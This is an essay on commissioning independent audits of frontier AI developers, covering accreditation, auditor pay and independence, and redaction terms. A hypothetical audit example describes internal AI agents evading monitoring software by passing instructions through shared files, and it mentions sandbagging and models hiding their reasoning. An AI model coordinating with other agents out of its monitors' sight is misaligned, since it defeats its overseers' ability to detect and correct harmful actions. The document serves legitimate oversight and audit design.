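The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 has sections on conflicts of interest, staff competence, outside technical experts, outsourcing, the time an audit should take, later surveillance and the suspension of certificates. These are sensible topics, and most AI evaluators have no comparable rulebook. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes the certification market as new, so certifiers have had little time to build a record.

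A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 shows that a certifier found that the organisation's management system met the standard, within the scope printed on the certificate. It doesn't show that any model is safe, because a developer could follow a certified risk review process exactly and still decide to release a model that helps people build weapons.

The relevant credential when choosing an auditor is accreditation, in which a recognised body confirms that a certifier is competent and impartial. ISO/IEC 42006 can supply the criteria. An accredited bidder has satisfied that body about how it audits management systems, which is useful if the scope includes governance, but accreditation is no evidence that its staff can tell whether a model is sandbagging. A bidder may also hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its own use of AI, which is unrelated to its skill as an auditor.

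### Who should count as qualified

Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, argues that the White House accord has a critical gap because it calls for independent assessments without specifying who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai wants minimum qualifications, transparent methods, disclosure of conflicts, independent reviews of assessors' quality and, "where appropriate", accreditation.

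Schellman sells such assessments, but the criticism is accurate, and the deadlines that followed in December did not fix the gap. Desai also concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

Others fear that formal qualifications would reward paperwork over technical skill. Brundage and colleagues, who favour accreditation, warn that rigid standards could turn audits into box-ticking, with companies and auditors aiming only for what the standard measures. Standards also usually take years to update, while AI changes within months. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field driven largely by traditional auditors, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital. If traditional audit firms write the entry rules, they may well require the qualifications they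 already hold.

Auditors surveyed in 2022 put mandatory audits at the top of a list of 13 regulatory measures and accreditation of auditors among the bottom three. O'Neil worried that official definitions of an audit would be too narrow, while Liz O'Sullivan, who ran another audit firm, worried that without a definition, "disingenuous businesses" would rush in to sell audits. New York City's experience supports O'Neil's concern. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the scope of the city's compulsory audits of hiring software appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

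A good accreditation scheme could avoid some of this by testing skills separately. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic tier covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity or alignment, and limited roles for people without accreditation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body to accredit auditors against minimum standards, and interface's *Position Statement* asks the EU's AI Office to run a scheme for evaluators. Until one of these schemes exists, a commissioning party should count accreditation in a bidder's favour for the governance part of an audit and test technical skill directly, for example by giving each bidder two days to find a known fault in a small model.

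### The shortage of auditors

The best-suited auditor may be too busy to take on the audit. METR had 35 staff in August and was offering salaries of up to $503,000 a year, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said METR could raise the money to grow several times over but could not find the people. Kahn adds that AI companies often hire away people with both technical and governance skills.

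Stricter laws would increase demand for auditors. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts bill that would require a compliance audit every year and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks roughly every four months. For the six companies that signed the White House accord, that would mean 24 audits and evaluations a year. If each took eight people three months, the work would require 48 full-time auditors, more than METR's entire staff. The numbers of people and months are guesses, but even half as many auditors would be a worrying number to need.

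Nat Purser of AVERI told Irwin that the task was "a really intensive ask" but not insurmountable. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on a bill under which the government would do some of the auditing while private capacity grows. Universities are another source of people, and Brundage and colleagues suggest extra training for researchers who already have the technical skills. They also point out that small auditors may turn down audits of the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits far larger than their fees. Employers' offers of half a million dollars suggest that the shortage is real, although many of the people who describe it work for groups that would benefit from more funding.

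Given the shortage, a developer that has to hire by a fixed date would do better to reserve named people early than to accept whoever is free. If necessary, it can start with a smaller scope.

### Scoring three bidders

Suppose the fictional developer from the scope example wants bids for its audit of internal AI agents. The auditor must check whether the monitoring software covers the agents' sessions, whether it detects harmful ones, and whether staff respond to alerts in time. Tests run from 5 April to 14 May 2027. Three bidders apply: a large accounting firm accredited to certify AI management systems, a non-profit evaluator with 14 staff, and a consortium of a security firm, a university laboratory and two former bank auditors.

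The safety committee of the developer's board scores each bidder from 0 to 5 on six criteria. It sets the weights before it opens the bids, requires a score of at least 3 on both expertise and independence, and looks at prices only after scoring.

| Criterion (weight) | Accounting firm | Non-profit evaluator | Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise for every claim (30) | 2: strong on records, but nobody can design agent tests | 3: excellent on detection, little practice with company records | 5: a specialist for each claim |
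| Published, repeatable method (20) | 3: for controls only | 5: full method and sample tests | 2: only the laboratory has published |
| Past reports and unwelcome findings (20) | 2: one redacted sample | 5: six public reports, two of them critical | 2: two client references |
| Independence policy (15) | 5: detailed and public | 3: public, but nothing on family ties | 3: the members' policies differ |
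| Named, available, signing staff (10) | 3: a partner signs, but the team has no names yet | 3: all named, but two of four are busy until June | 4: all named, and the security firm's director signs |
| Security of evidence (5) | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Weighted total out of 100 | 58 | 75 | 67 |

Each score is divided by 5 and multiplied by the weight, so the non-profit's 3 for expertise is worth 18 points. The accounting firm scores below the minimum for expertise, so its total doesn't matter. Its accreditation is evidence of competence, but mostly in work that this audit doesn't need.

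The non-profit leads by eight points, but the consortium would have won by 73 to 71 if the committee had moved ten points of weight from past reports to expertise. Anyone who can adjust the weights after reading the bids can practically choose the winner, so the committee should keep a dated copy of the weights.

The committee could offer the contract to the non-profit on three conditions. It must bring in the two former bank auditors, or people like them, to check the alert records. It must replace the two staff members who are busy until June, and its team must do all work with confidential records on the developer's secured computers. If it can't find these people by the end of February, the contract would go to the consortium, provided the consortium publishes its method before the tests begin.

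## Paying the auditor and protecting its independence

Illinois and California ban audit fees that depend on the result. Such a ban prevents the crudest kind of bribery, but Brundage and colleagues do not consider it sufficient.

### How a fixed fee can bias an audit

Suppose a developer pays an auditor $600,000 a year regardless of its findings. The auditor estimates a 90% chance that the developer will renew the contract after a favourable report and a 50% chance after a critical one. A critical report would then cost the auditor an average of $240,000 in next year's revenue (0.4 × $600,000), even though nobody has made a threat. The expected loss is larger if the auditor also sells the developer consulting, or hopes to.

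Evaluators who care little about money usually still care about access, because they need unreleased models for their work and the developer decides who gets them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) also points out that individual assessors may own shares in AI companies or later take jobs at companies they have assessed. A tester who hopes to join the developer has a reason to be lenient even if the testing firm could easily afford to lose the client. Brundage and colleagues add that bias in the client's favour can be unconscious, so honest auditors can have it too.

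### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that changing auditors' payment terms makes audits more truthful comes from audits of factory pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year randomised experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat.

Under a scheme dating from 1996, Gujarat's heavily polluting plants had to hire and pay a private auditor, who measured their pollution on three visits a year and reported to the regulator. As safeguards, audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type,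 cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. In 2009 and 2010, 240 of them continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
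- They had engineering colleges re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced and typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also re-checked some of the plants that chose their own auditors, without warning those auditors. The auditors had reported dust from boiler chimneys above the legal limit at only 7% of these plants, but the re-checks found it above the limit at 59%. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

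The four changes cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms, including 15 in the second year, worked under both systems at once. The same firm reported higher pollution at the plants assigned to it than at the plants that had chosen it, so differences between honest and dishonest firms cannot explain the result. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of the auditors' dust readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

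Plants in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the four economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits barely rose. The 0.21 estimate is somewhat fragile, since it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

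Honest reports posed the greatest risk to the dirtiest plants, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a separate part of the project that roughly doubled government inspections, from two to four per plant each year. According to the preliminary analysis, inspectors cited more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly.

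Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor could take the higher fee and still invent readings if there were no re-checks, and auditors known for leniency would still win work without random assignment. Duflo and colleagues estimate the reform's cost at around $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive.

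In 2015 Gujarat introduced software that randomly assigns auditors to plants across the state. Plants still pay, but at a fixed price, according to J-PAL. India's national environment audit rules also use random assignment (Vision IAS, *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, 2025). A company can therefore pay for its audit without choosing the auditor or negotiating the fee.

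#### What carries over to AI

AI developers, like Gujarat's plants, usually choose and pay their own auditors. The experiment suggests that certificates and written penalties are weak protection when the auditor's income depends on pleasing the company. The same audit firms also behaved differently under different contract terms, so whoever commissions an audit has reason to change those terms as well as vet the auditor.

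The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI audits. Regulators, auditors and plants already agreed that Gujarat's audits were unreliable, and nobody has shown that AI audits are as unreliable. A second team can measure dust from the same chimney with the same equipment, but much of an AI audit consists of judgements about documents, interviews and ambiguous behaviour, and the model may have changed since the first team left.

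Random assignment also works best with many interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. Frontier AI has only a handful of qualified groups, each with its own speciality, so a lottery could assign an expert on deception to examine data-centre security. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business. Gujarat's regulator could also shut down a plant, whereas most AI audits today have no regulator to act on their findings.

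### Enron, credit ratings and the auditing of auditors

In the early 2000s, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also earned millions of dollars from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than risk upsetting a valuable client. Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions.

The US Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the other services that auditors may sell to companies they audit. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. But companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, had asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly,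 but Congress did not do so.

Credit ratings have a similar problem, because the company that issues a bond often pays the agency that rates it. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This fits the theory that the agency favoured valuable clients, although the comparison was not a randomised experiment. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with rating agencies that required payment in advance. Advance payment reduces the incentive to inflate the current rating, but an agency still has an incentive to please the issuer to win future work.

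Brundage and colleagues propose a similar overseer for AI auditors. It would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. It could check an audit by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access, much like the re-checks in Gujarat. A significant share of its board would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, to keep them from controlling it. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage writes that AVERI will probably do some of this work itself, but with "soft pressure" instead of formal powers.

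Proper oversight is expensive, and an overseer can become less strict. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the PCAOB has approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which the SEC still has to clear, and plans to overhaul its inspections to find poor audits faster. But it has also proposed dropping a requirement that the largest auditors employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Outsiders would need to watch an overseer for AI in a similar way, because its existence alone would be little evidence of how well it inspects.

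### Company payment and its alternatives

Having the audited company pay has advantages. A developer can sign a contract within weeks, without waiting for a legislature or an industry fund. It may also open its systems more readily to auditors it has chosen. The company that creates the risk bears the cost instead of taxpayers. Reputation also offers some protection, since Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat.

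These advantages matter a lot while most developers have no legal duty to accept an auditor. But a company may cooperate because it can choose an agreeable auditor.

| Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited company | The company | Speed, cooperation, no public cost | The auditor wants repeat business |
| Audited company, at a fixed price | A regulator | The company cannot shop for a lenient auditor | Needs a law and enough suitable auditors |
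| Pooled industry fund | The fund | No direct commercial tie between company and auditor | Companies may control the fund or stop paying into it |
| Insurer | The insurer | The insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk | Little interest in losses that the policy does not cover |
| Customers | Customers, perhaps jointly | They want to know about faults before they buy | Each would prefer that the others paid |
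| Donors | Usually the auditor decides whom to examine | No fee from the company | Funding is unpredictable, and donors have their own interests |

Koivula and Tlaie favour a pooled fund run by an independent non-profit, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each leading developer might pay in 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company in 2025. Even $10 million would buy ten AAL-2 audits at the minimum estimate of $1 million each.

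One proposal is that the Frontier Model Forum could provide the first money for a fund to pay the assessors. That would be quick, but the Forum represents the companies that the assessors would examine. The fund would be more independent if most of its board came from outside the industry and the companies committed their money for several years, so that none could stop paying after a bad report.

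Insurers want accurate estimates of risk, and Brundage and colleagues think this option deserves particular attention. But if a policy pays out at most $500 million, a disaster that costs $50 billion is no worse for the insurer than one that costs $500 million. Koivula and Tlaie add that AI's potential risks are global and systemic, which makes them harder to insure than car accidents, and that insurers would need clear liability laws. Insurers may therefore pay for good audits of everyday product failures and neglect the worst risks.

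Donors already fund much of the field, but donations can also raise doubts about an auditor's independence. Brundage discloses that no donor provides a majority of AVERI's funding, but the donors include an AI insurer and some current and former employees of frontier AI companies. Several developers have also offered AVERI free use of their models. Donors' beliefs can also cause suspicion. Curi reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has funded a lot of work on AI risk. Disclosing such ties lets readers judge them but doesn't remove them.

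Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular payment model, because evidence on the alternatives is scarce. They wanted to see progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. A developer that has to hire an auditor this winter will probably have to pay the auditor directly and add safeguards for the auditor's independence to the contract.

### Why unpaid evaluators still depend on the company

Some evaluators, such as Transluce in its pilot at OpenAI, take no money from the developer. This removes the fee as a source of bias, but the developer can still refuse them access next time.

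Anthropic's arrangement with METR illustrates the problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It also announces that a METR team has started to receive employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices using equipment the company supplies. They need Anthropic's computers and permission to do this work, whoever pays their salaries.

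Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, partly because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at its discretion. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. These concerns are fair, but the conclusion seems too strong. METR criticised Anthropic's monitoring after its March exercise, and Anthropic gave it wider access in October. This is some evidence that criticism doesn't automatically end access, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if METR found something serious enough to stop a major release.

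A contract can make it harder for the developer to withdraw the auditor's access. It could guarantee access for two years and list the only grounds for ending it early. The developer could still break off the relationship, but the contract could require it to announce this publicly and give its reasons.

### Limits on revenue, shares and job moves

In other fields, a client typically counts as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the audit firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues agree that auditors should avoid depending heavily on one client, but doubt that these percentages suit frontier AI, because it has so few companies.

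A small auditor with a yearly income of $4 million might get $1.2 million, $1 million and $800,000 from three large developers, and the remaining $1 million from grants and smaller clients.

| Client | Fee | Share of income | Total income needed for a 15% limit | Total income needed for a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | $1.2 million | 30% | $8 million | $12 million |
| Developer B | $1 million | 25% | $6.7 million | $10 million |
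| Developer C | $800,000 | 20% | $5.3 million | $8 million |

The fees from each of the three clients exceed both limits. To keep all three at the same fees under a 15% limit, the auditor would have to double its income to $8 million without taking more from Developer A. If it cut its fees instead and its other income stayed at $1 million, it could charge each developer only about $273,000. That is less than the lowest estimate for an AAL-1 audit, so cutting fees this far would protect the auditor's independence but make its audits too shallow.

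Finding more frontier clients would not solve the problem either. An auditor whose only income was equal fees from the six companies in the White House accord would get 16.7% of its income from each. A 15% limit on income from any one client would require at least seven clients paying equal fees, and a 10% limit would require ten.

A large accounting firm could meet either limit and still have a conflict of interest. A firm with $10 billion in revenue could sell a developer $50 million of consulting and get only 0.5% of its revenue from that client, but the partner in charge of the account might owe most of their career to it. A sensible rule for AI would therefore take into account the team's dependence on a client as well as the firm's. For small auditors, the limit could start at perhaps 35% of revenue and fall over several years, with every client's share made public. The rule should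 also count free computing and model use as income.

Bans on shareholding are simpler in principle. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no direct equity in the audited company, and everyone else on the audit to disclose any they hold. A ban for all staff could exclude many experts, because former employees of private AI companies often cannot sell their shares quickly. Many people also own small stakes through index funds, and the rule for these should be more lenient than for direct holdings.

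Cooling-off periods require people to wait before they move between an auditor and a company it audits, in either direction. California's AB 1405 has a 12-month rule for former employees and bans job talks during an audit, but neither rule stops an auditor from joining the developer a week after signing the report. A contract can add a one-year waiting period. Longer periods would give more protection but could discourage people from becoming auditors in a field that already has too few.

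Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to rotate between companies after a set time. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditing the same plant did not prevent widespread false reports, so rotation alone is unlikely to be enough. Rotation would also force AI auditors to leave just as they come to understand a developer's systems.

### Terms for the agent audit

The invented developer that wants an audit of its internal AI agents could put these protections into its contract with the non-profit evaluator:

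- The safety committee of the board hires the auditor, and only the committee can dismiss it.
- Before tests start on 5 April 2027, the developer deposits the whole fee with an outside lawyer, who pays it in fixed instalments. The last one is due on delivery of the report, whatever the conclusion.
- The auditor and its specialists sell the developer nothing else from a year before the audit until a year after it.
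- Nobody on the audit team holds the developer's shares directly, discusses a job with it during the audit or joins it in the following 12 months.
- The developer publishes the fee and anything else of value that it gives the auditor.
- A university laboratory re-checks a random 20% of the detection tests and alert records.

The laboratory that re-checks the auditor's work should not compete for such audits, because a rival would gain from finding fault. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges that did the re-checks were never eligible to audit the plants in the experiment. Re-checking even a small sample can catch careless work. If the auditor misjudged 10 of 200 test sessions, a re-check of 40 sessions chosen at random would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of the errors.

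## Agreeing in advance who may redact and publish

Even an auditor with secure pay and wide access can be barred from sharing its findings outside the company. Before testing starts, the company and the auditor should agree on publication clauses in the contract that set out who approves the report, which passages the company may remove, and what the auditor may tell readers about the removals.

### The fight over publication in October 2026

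In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that outside evaluators should be free to report their main findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

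The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices could take trade secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work. Another was to stop anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide on their own methods, findings and publications. With new firms, it keeps the right to review and approve reports while they learn how its models work. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports, and said that it usually removes secret details and that evaluators can say when it has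 made large cuts.

The story relies on unnamed sources, but the companies' replies confirm much of it. Anthropic's exception for new firms matters most for the audits that developers have just promised the White House, because many of the auditors hired this winter will be new to their clients.

Reuters also saw one contract, but summaries of it conflict on whether evaluators may publish confidential details without the company's consent. According to Stan, they may, but Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* reports that contracts Reuters examined forbid it. Radar Digital's version is more plausible because it fits the terms that evaluators have disclosed.

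### What the disclosed terms allow

METR (2026) wrote the first draft of a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September. Anthropic could review and edit the draft, and METR approved the final text. On 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR kept its conclusions.

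That veto is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic had told Reuters a week earlier, because METR was an established partner. The likely explanation is that METR had agreed to the review before the new arrangement, which Anthropic announced on 15 October. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the arrangement let METR publish its conclusions without a company veto, but EconoTimes pointed out that Anthropic could still require some redactions.

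METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), both dated 5 November, set out the new terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

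OpenAI's terms vary by evaluator. Transluce has published its terms with OpenAI in some detail, and Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's. For METR, the clearest evidence on publication is its August investigation with Redwood Research into the Hugging Face break-in. Radar Digital describes that investigation.

| Evaluator and company | The company's power over the report | What limits that power |
|---|---|---|
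| Transluce at OpenAI | Sees the report first; may request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models | Transluce has editorial control, and may say if restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | May request redaction of confidential information, including evidence; can withhold the formal confirmation that Apollo needs to use what employees say | No redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect of redactions and report a refusal to confirm |
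| METR at OpenAI | Could remove non-public information from the August report | The report identified what it left out; in the current pilot, METR sets its own priorities within one training run |
| METR at Anthropic, earlier terms | Could edit the September summary, and veto or redact the October review | METR disclosed these rights to readers |
| METR at Anthropic, terms of the November reports | May redact any non-public information | METR may say whether this happened and whether findings depended on it |
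| New evaluators at Anthropic | May review and approve reports | Applies while the evaluator learns how the models work |

Payment varies too. Transluce and its staff take no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. METR took no payment for its November assessment of Anthropic but received free tokens, the units in which developers sell use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR relies on donations, and several developers give it access and tokens for its research.

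### The right to publish and the company's first look

A veto over publication does damage even if the company never uses it. Readers of the October review know that Anthropic allowed it to be published, but they can't know whether Anthropic would have allowed a harsher one.

One easy remedy is for the auditor to announce the audit, its scope and the expected date of the report before work begins. Transluce did most of this on 13 November, some weeks before its pilot was due to start, so people will ask why if no report appears next year.

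The company should still see a draft so that it can correct errors of fact and spot a password or a customer's name that the auditor overlooked. But its comments can lead the auditor to change more than factual errors. Radar Digital reports that METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their August report after OpenAI commented. They also stated that they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions, apart from the exclusions they identified.

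Some of those changes may have improved the report. But far fewer people read a finding once it moves from the first page to an appendix, and no rule on redaction covers such a move. The auditor should therefore be free to reject any comment that does not concern an error or a permitted redaction. It could also list the changes it made at the company's request and publish the list with the report.

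The company's review of the draft needs a deadline, because a company that can delay publication indefinitely has something close to a veto. A report on a model's safeguards is of little use to customers once the company has replaced the model. Ten working days should be enough for most reports, and the contract should treat no reply by the deadline as consent to publish.

### Permitted grounds for redaction

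In its September open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum accepts a time-limited redaction process that protects only intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. The standard in METR's November reports, "any non-public information", is far wider. It covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns, including the date of a meeting or the number of people on a safety team.

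"Intellectual property" can also be interpreted broadly, so the company should give a reason for each redaction and the auditor should be able to comment on it. There is a precedent in METR's (2026) March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which discussed five redactions, each labelled in a footnote. Anthropic had attributed four to intellectual property, but METR found that one of these contained commercially sensitive information and no intellectual property. METR also thought that the fifth, labelled "public safety", concerned Anthropic's operational security as well. It largely accepted the redactions, with a reservation about one, and judged that disclosure would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without the public learning much more about the risk.

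Readers of that review learn much more than they would from black bars alone. The company also has a reason to label its redactions accurately, because it knows that someone who has read the hidden passage will publicly judge whether the label fits.

The auditor will also want to withhold some material. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to state explicitly what a test is for and what kind of use it represents. The British government's AI Security Institute summarises the paper as a case for maximum transparency that still allows evaluators to withhold sensitive details, such as test data on weapons or cyberattacks and methods for getting past safeguards. The auditor should label its own omissions separately, so that readers can tell who decided on each one.

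### When the evidence for bad news is confidential

Apollo's terms forbid OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This is a good rule, but a company can follow it and still have almost all of a report redacted for other reasons.

One claim in the invented developer's audit of its internal AI agents was that the monitoring software flags at least 90% of harmful test sessions. Suppose the auditor runs 200 such sessions and the software flags 150, or 75%. In 44 of the 50 misses, the agents had passed instructions to each other through shared files, which the software does not read.

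The developer leaves in the conclusion that the claim is false, but asks the auditor to remove the explanation about shared files and the 75% rate. An attacker or a badly behaved agent could exploit the explanation, and an attacker could infer from the rate that one attempt in four gets through. Both requests have a real security reason. The published report then states that the software missed its target, but gives no figure or cause. The developer tells journalists that it narrowly missed a demanding threshold, and nobody outside can contradict it.

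In AI, trade secrets often overlap with the information needed to assess risk. A person with knowledge of the companies' past dealings told Reuters that what developers regard as crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, a new training method may be both a company's most valuable secret and the reason its model learned to hide its reasoning.

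A right to state the effect of redactions would let the auditor add a few sentences:

> At the company's request, we removed the measured detection rate and the main cause of the failures. Our conclusion depends on both. The software missed the threshold by a wide margin, and most failures had a single cause.

The reader still has to trust the auditor, but the developer can no longer describe the result as a near miss. An auditor's statement about the redactions is just as useful when they are harmless. In its *Frontier Risk Report* on four companies, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

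The right has limits. Some secrets are hard to describe even in outline, as METR found in November when Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. An auditor who hopes to be invited back may also understate the effect of redactions, for example by writing that they "somewhat limited" a section when they removed most of its substance.

The parties can reduce the problem by deciding what to publish before they know the results. In March, the invented developer and its auditor could agree to publish the detection rate to the nearest ten percentage points and keep the causes of failures confidential. The developer then can't publish a rate of 96% as proof of quality but withhold a rate of 75% as a security risk.

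### Staff, interviews and unreleased models

OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who will work in its offices, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company is entitled to keep someone with a record of leaks away from its model weights, but it could also use this power to reject a known critic for their opinions by claiming a conflict of interest. The contract can require a written reason for each refusal and allow the auditor to publish the number of refusals.

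The proposed ban on working at two developers at once would be tolerable for individuals. Applying it to whole organisations would prevent METR from working at OpenAI and Anthropic in the same month, and a field with so few evaluators would lose much of its capacity. The proposal to have employees watch the evaluators needs an exception for interviews, because an engineer is unlikely to criticise the release process in front of a colleague from the legal department. In its letter, the Forum asks for candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff.

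Apollo may not publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule has some merit, because employees misremember things and a single disgruntled person should not be able to put an accusation into an audit report. But it works badly for facts that leave no record. If three engineers tell Apollo that a manager asked them to ignore an alert, and nobody wrote it down, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but readers won't learn what the engineers said.

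A better clause would let the auditor publish a statement the company has not confirmed if at least two employees made it separately. The report would present the statement as testimony, leave out the employees' names and print the company's reply beside it.

The ban on publishing Transluce's results on internal-only models may be a greater loss to the public. Suppose OpenAI's tests catch 95 of 100 deceptive answers from a released model and 60 of 100 from a newer internal one. Transluce's public report could include only the first figure, although the second matters more to anyone worried about what OpenAI is building. Apollo's second report is to cover internal use, so OpenAI evidently considers at least part of the subject publishable.

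A company may want to withhold audit results so that competitors don't learn how capable its next model is. That reason no longer applies once the model is on sale, so the restriction on publishing could end then, or after six months if the company never releases the model. Until the restriction ends, the auditor should be free to say whether the published results fairly represent the unpublished ones.

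### Who settles a dispute

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about a redaction or about access, they first try to settle it with Transluce's contact at the company. Transluce can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It may also approach the committee directly. The committee always receives the complete, unredacted findings, so a manager who is embarrassed by a finding can't keep it from them.

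The committee belongs to one of the two sides, though it may well be fair. The terms also give OpenAI the right to "request" redactions but don't make clear whether Transluce may refuse. A contract should name someone to settle any remaining disagreement between the board committee and the auditor, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, both under signed confidentiality agreements. It should also specify what happens to the report until that decision is made. The simplest arrangement is to publish the report on time without the disputed passage, mark the gap as disputed, and restore the passage if the auditor wins.

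An auditor also needs protection after publication. The Forum's letter asks for safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. An honest company loses nothing by promising not to sue over a report that followed the agreed procedure.

### Describing the conditions of work: the AEF-1 standard

The other clauses do little for readers who don't know about them. The auditor therefore needs a right to publish the conditions of its work, including its access, payment and conflicts of interest, and the company's rights over the text. Without such a right, outsiders might never have heard that Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about the pilot's scope.

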